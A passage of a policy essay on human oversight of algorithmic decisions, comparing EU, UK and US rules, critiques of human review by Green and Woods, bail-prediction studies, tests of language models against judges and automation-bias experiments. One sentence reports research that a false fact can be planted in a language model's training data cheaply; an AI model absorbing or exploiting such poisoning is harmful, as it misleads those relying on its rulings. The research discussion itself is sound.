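Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considers the wider system of protection inadequate. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, describes a "patchy and confused" set of laws with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee heard evidence of AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and of prisoner profiling that falls disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people. It also found that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. This seriously weakens safeguards like those in Article 22C, three of which work only if the person uses them.

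The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objects that technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. The government had two months, until mid-November, to respond.

### Three American states

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the states have made different choices.

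California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules do not apply if a human is involved. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

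Without such a person, the business must tell people about the technology before using it on them, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. The business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result, so California also accepts a human either before the decision or after it. A separate, stricter state law on health insurance allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary.

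Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, applied whenever AI was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, even if a person made the final decision. Someone who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Businesses objected to the cost of the Act as a whole, and in 2025 legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite.

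Virginia's 2025 law covers only criminal justice. The responsible official must make every decision about matters such as bail, prosecution, sentencing and parole, and lawyers can challenge the use of an AI tool as they would other evidence. New Jersey's bail hearings, described earlier, would easily meet these requirements. A hearing where the judge always follows the score might also meet them, because the law doesn't list what the human must do. It relies on the adversarial process, which works better for a defendant with an attentive lawyer.

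### One benefit refusal under three sets of rules

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent after losing her job. Software compares her with past applicants, estimates an 81% chance that her claim is ineligible, and recommends refusal because of undeclared income. An official with full legal authority to decide sees the score and a two-line summary, and signs the refusal after forty seconds. The official does not open her bank statements, which show that the "income" was a loan repayment from her sister.

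In the EU, the refusal has a legal effect, so the dispute is about whether it was solely automated. The official had authority, but did not consider the relevant data and had no influence on the result. Under the regulators' guidelines, the decision therefore counts as solely automated, and Article 22 applies. There is no contract, and consent is a poor basis when someone needs the money, so the office needs a law that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants. Without one, the refusal breaches the GDPR. Once the AI Act's duties apply, they would also cover the scoring system, however carefully the official read the file.

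In the UK, the official fails the ICO's test for much the same reasons, but the consequence is milder. The office may still refuse the applicant automatically, as long as it tells her the decision was automated and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If the software had used medical records to assess a disability benefit, Article 22B would apply, and the office would need her explicit consent or a legal basis backed by a substantial public interest.

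California's rules would not help her, because they apply to businesses and not to public benefits offices. She would have to rely on older rights to a hearing under benefits law. The test would apply if a mortgage lender treated her the same way. Because the employee who signed did not analyse the output or the bank statements, the law would treat the lender as having used the technology without human involvement. The lender should then have told her about the system beforehand and offered her an opt-out or a human appeal.

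| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a public benefits office? | Yes | Yes | No, but covers a private lender |
| The reviewer signs without looking | Unlawful unless an exception applies, here probably an authorising law | Lawful with four safeguards, and stricter limits for sensitive data | Lawful with notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal |
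| The reviewer really examines the case | Article 22 does not apply | The restrictions and safeguards do not apply | The rules do not apply |

A harder case is an official who spends ten minutes on the bank statements but does not know what "81" means or how often the software is wrong. Under the EU guidelines, the reviewer should be competent to change the decision, which a good benefits officer arguably is without understanding the software. The ICO asks for training in the system's logic and limits, and California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output. This official could fail both of those tests yet be the one most likely to find the sister's loan repayment, so a test that emphasises understanding the software can undervalue knowledge of the claimant's file.

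### The reward for adding a signature

As the bottom row of the table shows, the special rules in all three places do not apply to a decision if a person is meaningfully involved in it. The organisation is the first to judge whether its own reviewers qualify, so it has an incentive to find that they do.

An office that issues 10,000 refusals a month would need about 111 hours to sign them at forty seconds each, which is less than one full-time job. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours, or the work of about eleven people. If the office can present the forty-second signatures as human decisions, it avoids both careful review and the safeguards for automated decisions. The claimant could then be worse off than if no one had signed. If the UK office had admitted that the refusal was automated, it would have had to give her an explanation and a human to talk to. Once an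 official has signed, the office can tell her that a person made the decision, and she has no way of knowing that the official spent only forty seconds on it.

The token-gesture tests exist to prevent this, and they can make the incentive useful. An organisation that must show real analysis in every case may decide that it can avoid the rules only by paying for proper reviewers. This works only if someone checks, and regulators and courts have so far examined only a small share of these arrangements.

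Legislators can also give organisations less reason to pretend that a human was involved in a decision. Britain has done this to some extent, perhaps unintentionally. An EU organisation that admits to full automation may have broken the law, whereas a British one usually only has to provide the safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend. The drawback is that more people will receive decisions that no one considered beforehand.

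The other method is to attach duties to the use of the software, as the AI Act does and Colorado's original law did. An office gains little by adding a human signature if the same duties apply with or without it. But the builder of a system on the Annex III list can still argue that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human who decides. The builder must document that assessment, and cannot make the argument for a system that profiles people, such as the software that scored the rent claim. The argument might succeed for a tool that summarises bank statements, even if the summary left out the sister's loan and the official read nothing else.

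## The case that human oversight gives false assurance

The laws described above set different tests for a reviewer, but all depend on the reviewer being able to do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that people mostly cannot. He adds that requiring them to try does harm, because it makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

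### What 41 policies require

Green searched for recent laws and bills, read academic work and news coverage, and looked up documents from the sellers and managers of risk-assessment tools. This produced 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about two controversial kinds of American tool. One kind scores criminal defendants, and the other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate. Because Green assembled the collection by hand, the counts are better evidence of what policymakers have tried than of how common each approach is.

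Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, often by pointing out that staff may override the tool, and ten of the fourteen concern the two American tools. The other seven, including guidance from the EU's data protection regulators and the ICO, require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green finds fault with each approach. Restricting solely automated decisions changes little in courts and child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision already, and elsewhere an agency can get around the restriction by adding a token reviewer. Twelve of these laws give people a right to human review afterwards, which helps only those who know about it and use it. Letting people override the algorithm helps only if they can tell when it is wrong, and Green concludes from experiments and court data that their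 overrides usually make decisions worse. Requiring reviewers to understand the system may not help either, because in some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green attributes these conclusions to "the vast majority" of the research, but mentions an exception in which an evaluation found that Allegheny's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. Human oversight may therefore work for some combinations of task, tool and staff, but an agency that has never tested its own combination doesn't know whether oversight works there.

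### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Green's second claim is that when people object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, officials promise that a human will make the final decision, which weakens the objection even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

The main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool, so it required a list of warnings with each score and held that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular because the tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use it if it may not change any.

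That is a little unfair to the court, since evidence can tip a borderline case without determining the sentence by itself. But Green's larger complaint still holds. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and relied on judges to make up for its flaws, when it could have kept the tool out of sentencing until someone improved it. Green applies the same reasoning to any agency that trusts an algorithm only if staff override it often.

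A human reviewer also gives officials someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible. The investigators had become what some researchers call a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and its buyers.

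Officials in these cases used human review as a defence, but the cases do not show how often the promise of review led an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Without that promise, some agencies might have dropped the tool, and others might have automated the decision completely.

*Humanwashing* gives its name to cases where a seller or commentator mentions a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", where a company advertises its environmental virtues and keeps quiet about the damage. The paper attributes the problem partly to the "loop" metaphor. Engineers first used it for machines such as remotely operated robots, which send information to a person and receive instructions back. In everyday speech, being "kept in the loop" means only being informed, so a buyer may think a person controls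 the system when that person only receives its results.

Baum and Laux's stricter definition removes that ambiguity, but does not show that the person improves anything. To check this, *Humanwashing* advises anyone who sees the phrase to ask whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect.

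### Why a better tool can have a worse monitor

Researchers who study pilots, drivers and plant operators have long known that people who supervise a reliable machine become complacent and stop checking it. Some now call this the control problem. It affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. Frequent failures keep people alert, but they come to see checking as a waste of time when the machine is nearly always right.

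Better software can lead to more harm if officials check it less carefully, as some invented figures show. Suppose a benefits office processes 1,000 claims with software that gets 100 of them wrong. Its officials are wary and catch 80 of the errors, so 20 claimants suffer. The office then buys software that makes only 30 errors, but the officials come to trust it and catch only six, so 24 claimants suffer. If a third version made only ten errors, at most ten claimants would suffer even if the officials stopped checking, fewer than with either earlier version.

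Those who apply the control problem to algorithmic decisions argue that when the stakes are high, an agency should generally not use a decision tool unless it is significantly better than a human at the task, because only then does complacency stop mattering much. If no tool is that good at the whole task, the agency can automate the parts that software does almost perfectly and leave people substantive work on the rest. They make an exception for plainly imperfect tools that offer information people lack, such as some risk scores. The faults of these tools are obvious enough to keep people thinking, but complacency becomes a danger again as the tools improve.

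New Zealand's accident compensation agency offers an example of dividing the task between software and staff. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. In 2018 it described new software that could approve simple claims but not decline any, and that passed the rest to staff. Kentucky's rule-based releases work similarly. A mistaken approval costs money, but no injured person loses treatment because of an unchecked refusal. Staff may still be more suspicious of a claim if they know the software did not clear it.

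Showing that a system is "better than a human" is also harder for some decisions than for others. A court can count missed hearings, but no later event shows whether a sentence was just. Where researchers can measure performance, there is some evidence for the control problem. *Humanwashing* cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved performance where the AI was not better.

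### One reviewer, several jobs

Crootof and colleagues trace many of these failures to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that algorithms handle unusual cases badly and people handle them well, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. They may get the weaknesses of both, such as a slow process in which a biased official undoes the algorithm's consistency.

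Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, both with and without human review. With no human involved, the system made accusations, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of the accused never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. Defenders of human review can point out that the error rate was less than half as high with a reviewer, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. Green's supporters can answer that a reviewer who lets through that many false accusations is a poor safeguard, and that the agency should never have switched the system on.

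Crootof and colleagues' list of nine roles includes some that have little to do with the quality of decisions. A "warm body" preserves a job, and a "stand-in" shows that someone has done something about automation. Other roles conflict. A reviewer who bends a rule to fit one claimant's circumstances makes it harder to treat similar claimants alike. If the reviewer is there to slow the process down, an employer who counts closed files will see good work as poor performance. And a reviewer who must both catch errors and justify outcomes can justify an outcome so well that it hides an error they missed. For example, the official who refused the woman's rent claim could have written her a considerate, well-argued letter that still mistook a loan repayment for undeclared income.

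*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human oversight fails and finds that the causes are often outside the reviewer's control. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on builders does not adequately address causes in a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, an official with forty seconds per file may be fully aware of the bias but have no time to resist it.

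### Approval before use

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the person reviewing each case to the decision to adopt the algorithm. The agency would have to show that using the algorithm is justified before adopting it. Green does not want governments to remove the human and let algorithms run alone.

1. **Is the use acceptable at all?** Some uses should be banned however accurate the algorithm is. Green puts police facial recognition in this group.
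2. **Does the decision suit an algorithm?** The agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and whether rigorous, open tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate and fair enough for the stakes.
3. **Can people work with it?** The agency tests the combination of people and algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory setting, then with the officials who would use it. It also plans how to monitor them afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
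4. **Does the public agree?** The agency publishes its justification, and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it.

The second step produces four possible answers.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
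| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Software that checks whether a claimant's savings exceed a legal limit belongs at the bottom left, and adding much human involvement could make it worse. A bail decision, by contrast, needs much discretion. If New Jersey's Public Safety Assessment counts as trustworthy, the state would have to show that judges decide better with it than without it. The state might not reach that stage, because New Jersey's public could object at the first step, much as a coalition of 62 European civil society groups has called for strict limits on risk assessment in criminal justice.

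For the third step, the benefits office could give its officials a set of old files, some with known mistakes such as a loan counted as income, and see how many mistakes they catch in the time they normally have. This would be cheap and revealing, but officials who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Gaube and colleagues also warn that the legal criteria for oversight are hard to turn into measures. The office can count missed loans, but it has no set of correct answers for judging whether an official treated claimants fairly.

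Green models the last step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, as they already do for new regulations. Green concedes that getting the public to take part in earnest is an unsolved problem. A majority might also approve a tool whose errors fall mainly on a minority.

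A proposal called institutionalised distrust would extend this scrutiny to the overseers. It borrows from democratic theory the idea that people can trust a government partly because elections, courts and divided powers guard against bad officials. Applied to AI, it would have organisations justify their oversight with evidence, share some decisions among several people, limit the terms and powers of auditors, publish how oversight works, and let people challenge its failures. Some of these measures can also weaken oversight. Replacing auditors regularly keeps them from growing too close to the companies they inspect, but it also loses their experience. When two people share a check, each may leave it to the other.

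*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) doubts that any periodic oversight can keep up with automated decisions. It proposes institutions that work continuously, in which software picks out the decisions that need human judgment and people remain accountable. This would make large volumes of decisions manageable, but no one would see an error in a case the software did not pick out.

### What remains if reviewers miss errors

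Green's evidence is mostly about accuracy, so its bearing on dignity depends on which of two arguments distinguished by Crootof and colleagues is being made. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. In the weaker version, the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to someone's account or considering that person's circumstances.

Error rates do not refute the strong version, though Green could reply that governments usually present human review as protection against mistakes, so it is fair to judge it on that basis. The evidence is a greater challenge to the weaker version. If a score changes what officials pay attention to without their noticing, as some experiments suggest, the official hearing a claimant may no longer be fully listening. This is a reason to withhold the score from the official at least until after the hearing,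 but it does not weaken the case for holding one.

Green and Sharkey therefore disagree less than it first appears. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances require human judgment, and wants people to make them without the algorithm when it is untrustworthy. Both reject having software propose decisions and an official approve them, though Green would accept this if there were evidence that it works.

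Responsibility is harder to separate from competence. A reviewer can be responsible without being right every time, just as a doctor who sometimes misses a diagnosis is still responsible for patients. Green would reduce operators' blame, without making them immune from it, where an agency gave them a flawed algorithm or a task that no one had shown people could do. On this view, evidence that reviewers cannot detect errors weakens the claim that they are responsible and strengthens the case for blaming whoever gave them the role.

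### The claimant whose case went wrong

Suppose the benefits office had followed Green's procedure by testing the software and its officials, publishing the results, and winning approval at a public meeting. The woman whose loan repayment looked like income could still be wrongly refused, as one of the mistakes the tests predicted. She would need someone who will check her bank statements and has the power to reverse the refusal.

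In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues that the person affected by a decision matters as well as the official, and needs notice, reasons and an effective way to challenge the result. Institutional approval does not provide these in an individual case unless the approving body makes them a condition.

Green's best answer is that individual remedies reach too few people. Michigan eventually reversed 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, but many of the people in those cases had already lost wages to a system that a modest test might have stopped. Testing a system before it is used protects claimants who never appeal. An agency can also offer appeals to claimants whom the tests failed to help, and Green's proposal does not require agencies to abolish appeals.

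The burden of proof in Green's scheme is more contentious. Officials keep deciding alone until an agency shows that an algorithm helps them, but no one has to show that officials decide well alone. If they wrongly refuse more claims than the software would, the delay while the agency gathers its evidence harms claimants.

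## The case for letting a machine decide without a human

Green would leave decisions with officials until an agency shows that an algorithm helps them. In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Keane Woods suggests the opposite default, under which a machine does a job unless someone makes the case for a person. Courts would use algorithms for bail, for example, unless there was a compelling due process argument against doing so. He argues that human officials already make many bad decisions, and that people who look only at the machine's faults leave those decisions in place.

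### The comparison Woods asks for

Woods believes that people hold machines to a standard they would never apply to one another. In 2018 Reuters reported that a hiring tool developed by Amazon favoured men. Amazon kept its human screeners, although Woods found nothing in the coverage to show that the tool was worse than the screeners. Critics also want full explanations of algorithms' decisions, while human judges regularly issue orders without giving reasons.

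A policymaker should therefore compare the machine with whoever does the job now. If judges wrongly jail 100 people a year and a program would wrongly jail 60, Woods would use the program and keep trying to improve it. To make the comparison, the policymaker has to define a good decision, since a program might be more accurate than judges but treat people less equally. The comparison should also allow for future improvement, because a program is far easier to correct than a judge. Woods would even accept a machine that is worse than people today, given high confidence that it would soon be better.

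Like Green, Woods worries that people in the loop override good advice and follow bad advice. He thinks that for some tasks a machine alone is safest, a person alone comes next, and the two together are worst. This ranking comes from debates about partly self-driving cars, but courts show signs of a similar problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Where Woods's ranking holds, a law that requires human review imposes the worst arrangement, and he would consider banning people from the loop.

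His point about progress is harder to accept for courts than for software that harms no one while it improves. A man jailed this year because of a poor program gains nothing from a better version next year. A court could reduce this problem by running the program alongside its judges and ignoring its output until it performed as well as they did.

Woods also denies that anyone has a right to a human decision regardless of the results. A defendant might offer to accept the risk of a less accurate human judge, but Woods replies that slower courts and worse rulings would harm other people too. This reply is about consequences, so it will not persuade someone who objects to automated judgment on grounds of dignity.

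### Volokh's contest for judges

Woods's comparison requires some measure of a good decision, but a disputed point of law has no agreed correct answer to check a decision against. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes persuasiveness as the measure.

Volokh builds up to the AI judge from lesser jobs. A court should accept software as an interpreter if it translates as well as human interpreters do, and clients should accept software that writes briefs if the briefs persuade. A judge could then use software as a staff attorney, first to write up the judge's decisions and later to propose them as well. If its opinions regularly beat those of human judges in a blind contest, Volokh argues, people should in principle accept the software as a judge, provided it is adequately protected against hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) sums up his position as "Intelligent is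 as intelligent does", meaning that the software should be assessed by its results, whether or not it thinks as a person does.

Lawyers assess rulings in much this way, by asking whether the reasons convince them. But a contest could reward good writing more than good judgment. If the same program can write a winning opinion for either side, winning does not show that it picks the right side. The evaluators would need at least the full record and both parties' arguments, and ideally the program's best opinion for the opposite result.

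Volokh doubted in 2019 whether software would ever write so well. In April 2026 the legal scholar Eric Posner told an audience that AI opinions can be difficult to distinguish from human ones, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Security may now be the harder condition to meet. A speaker at a Harvard Law School panel described research by Google computer scientists, which found that someone could plant a false fact in a language model's training data for as little as $60. A company facing a very large claim could afford to spend much more.

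### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that a program could outperform judges comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 who came before a judge for a decision on release. They trained a program to predict whether a defendant would miss court, based on age, current charge and criminal history, then tested it on cases it had not seen.

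Some of the judges' decisions looked plainly mistaken. Judges released nearly half of the one percent of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear in court.

Comparing the program with judges across all cases is harder, because no one knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The judge may also have jailed him for a reason missing from the data, such as something he said at the hearing. If so, he is riskier than a released defendant with the same record, and the program would underestimate the risk of releasing him.

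Kleinberg and colleagues' main solution is to compare lenient and strict judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten the program rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are known. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the program chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

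This method can estimate only the effects of jailing more people than a lenient judge would. To estimate what would happen if the program made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. They then checked how far the results depended on that assumption. In the simulation, the program could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. They found that it could make either improvement while also reducing racial disparities.

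These are large gains, and even half of the second would keep many people out of jail. But the study was a simulation, and no one was released on the program's advice. It cannot show how police, prosecutors or defendants would change their behaviour once they knew the rules. The results also depend on what the researchers chose to measure. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, they predicted only failure to appear and left out whether to set bail and at what amount. A judge who releases a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant cares for a small child would count as having made a mistake, even if the judge understood the risk.

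The economist Ashesh Rambachan has since tried to separate prediction errors from differences in what judges value or know. Courthouse News reports his estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This supports part of Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion. The estimate is a minimum, so the remaining judges may or may not make such mistakes too.

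### Language models and judges decide the same case

Unlike bail programs, which predict behaviour, Volokh's AI judge would have to apply law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The defendant, a military chief, had supplied an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Participants received different versions of the case. The precedent favoured either upholding or reversing his conviction, and he was either remorseful and active in postwar reconciliation or unrepentant and contemptuous of the tribunal.

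Posner and Saran ran the model 25 times on each of the four versions. When precedent favoured conviction, the model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, whether the defendant was remorseful or unrepentant. The judges upheld it every time for the unrepentant man but only about 40 percent of the time for the remorseful one. No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. When precedent favoured reversal, the difference between the model and the judges was not statistically significant. The students behaved much like the model.

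The experiment has several weaknesses. The sample of judges was small, and the precedents were not binding, so judges were free to depart from them. Remorse might also be relevant to the defendant's intent. GPT-4o could not process the longest documents, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a more ordinary case, which the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car crash while her friend is driving, and her pain and other non-economic losses come to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not. The friends live in one of these states and crash in the other, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. A judge in Wyoming must follow the rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. A judge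 in South Dakota uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the friends' home state.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy for either party made no significant difference to the model or the judges. The judges seem instead to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31 percent of their cases although the law called for it in 46 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Only older models that do not reason step by step before answering did worse than the judges, and the gap was slight. Woods wants policymakers to take this kind of rapid improvement into account.

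Even a perfect score covers only part of a judge's job, because the materials included an earlier judge's findings of fact and the model did not have to decide which witness to believe. Also, 200 runs of GPT-5 are closer to one judge answering 200 times than to 200 judges agreeing.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tested models on sentencing, where there is no agreed correct answer. It used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, and every model deviated from it less than the judges did. This is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, though the paper treats it as a sign of greater accuracy. Suppose three judges would impose three, four and five years, and a program always imposes four and a half. The program is six months from the judges' average, while the judges are eight months from it on average. But if the right sentence is three years,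 the program is wrong by 18 months and the judges by 12 on average.

### Whether a judge should always follow the law

Posner and Saran call the models formalists, meaning that they apply legal rules and ignore everything else. Formalism would appeal to the driver in the accident case, who would have to pay about half of an uncapped award himself. He is entitled to have the case decided under the law the legislature passed, and a judge who dislikes the cap has no authority to repeal it.

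Kieffaber (2026) argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that textualists, who believe judges should apply the words of a law as written, should welcome machines that do this better than people. He imagines a new country where elected legislators write the laws and a state language model called "Judge.AI" applies them. Judge.AI could also give people advisory opinions before they act, which no ordinary court has time to do for everyone.

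Posner is much less enthusiastic. In his 2026 lecture, reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. Legal realists hold that judges have always departed from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, and that this helps the law develop and keeps it acceptable to the public. Models learn from published opinions, in which judges give the "official story" that they merely follow the law. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the human judges.

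The accident case gives each side some support. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, so judges who avoided the cap there may have been using discretion that the law allows. Posner and Saran accept that such rulings may not be errors. That defence does not work for Wyoming, where the rule is clear. Judges there applied the cap eight percentage points less often than the law required, compared with 17 points in South Dakota. These gaps are rough estimates because about eight judges decided each version of the case.

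### Arbitration and the Estonian robot judge

Private arbitration is a likely place for AI to start deciding disputes, because the parties can agree to it in advance. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are decided from documents without a hearing. The software summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final award. Woods would ask whether the arbitrator's changes improve the awards. The association could test this by having other arbitrators compare the drafts and final versions without knowing which is which.

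Estonia does not let AI decide court cases, though articles often describe it as the country that built a robot judge. The story goes back to a 2019 report in *Wired* that the justice ministry had asked for an AI judge to decide small claims of less than €7,000. In February 2022 the ministry publicly denied having such a project or developing AI to replace human judges. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

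### Objections to removing the person

A program needs instructions, but people disagree about what a decision should achieve. Bail decisions have to weigh appearance in court, safety, equal treatment and the harm that jail does to families. Fairness also has several meanings that cannot all hold at once. If police records show different rates of missed hearings for two groups, a score that is equally accurate for both will usually flag more people wrongly in one of them. Woods replies that judges make the same trade-offs without admitting it, and that writing a program makes them explicit. He also concedes that an algorithm is the wrong choice if people do not want to be explicit about their goals. That could rule out algorithms for much of sentencing, where legislators often list punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation without ranking them.

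Woods acknowledges that a program can repeat one error across thousands of cases, as Michigan's fraud software did. Supporters of automation can answer that a repeated error is easier to find and correct than the scattered errors of a thousand officials, but that is true only if the error leaves evidence. If a bail program wrongly jailed everyone with a certain kind of record, no one would find out that they would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues could detect mistakes because human judges disagreed about whom to release, and a program that decided every case would remove that disagreement. Courts could preserve some evidence by releasing a few borderline defendants at random, but they would have to defend using a lottery to decide who goes to jail.

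Woods is also wary of the companies that would own these systems. A court that replaced its judges with even an excellent program could become dependent on the supplier and find it hard to refuse a price increase or an unwelcome update.

Other critics deny that good results are enough. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any person or computer can produce text, and that supporters of language models cannot plausibly explain what makes that text a legitimate legal interpretation. Kieffaber's imaginary country suggests one answer, since its constitution gives the model authority much as real constitutions give it to judges. Citizens who had voted for that arrangement would have less reason to complain than a defendant who never agreed to it. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the related claim that language models can make judging more objective. Someone still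 has to choose the model and word the instructions, and Posner and Saran cite tests in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to identical legal questions up to half the time. GPT-5's consistency in the accident case weakens the objection about unstable answers, but it does not remove the human choices involved in using a model.

Finally, the law changes partly because judges refuse to apply existing rules. Fourteen US state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages like the one in Kansas, and a strict formalist might never have done so. Kieffaber's textualist would leave such changes to legislators. Volokh's test allows more, because a program could win his contest with a persuasive argument for a new rule. Software might then change citizens' rights, with no judge for them to question or vote out. A state could automate routine rulings and keep human judges for appeals,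 but it would need another way to train them, since many appeal judges now learn by deciding ordinary cases.

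## Do people notice when a machine is wrong?

Green and Woods reach opposite conclusions about who should decide, but both believe that people are bad at spotting a machine's mistakes. Green found that policymakers who assume people are good at it rarely cite evidence, and that those who cite evidence usually express doubts, especially about reviewers who rely too heavily on the machine. Psychologists were measuring how well people spot machine errors in simulated cockpits by the 1990s. Later experiments with risk scores found that people also reject correct machine outputs.

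### An aid that fails without warning

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, distinguished two kinds of error that a computer aid can lead its user to make. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's recommendation even though better information contradicts it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Of the 100 events,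 the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 percent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 percent), although the correct readings were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

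The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those who did not. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which events are dangerous to miss. But the students added almost nothing as a check on the aid, which was right on 88 events by itself.

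The students guessed that the aid had announced about 81 percent of events, when it had announced 94 percent, so exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain these results. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task made more of both kinds of error, although this is only a correlation among 39 people.

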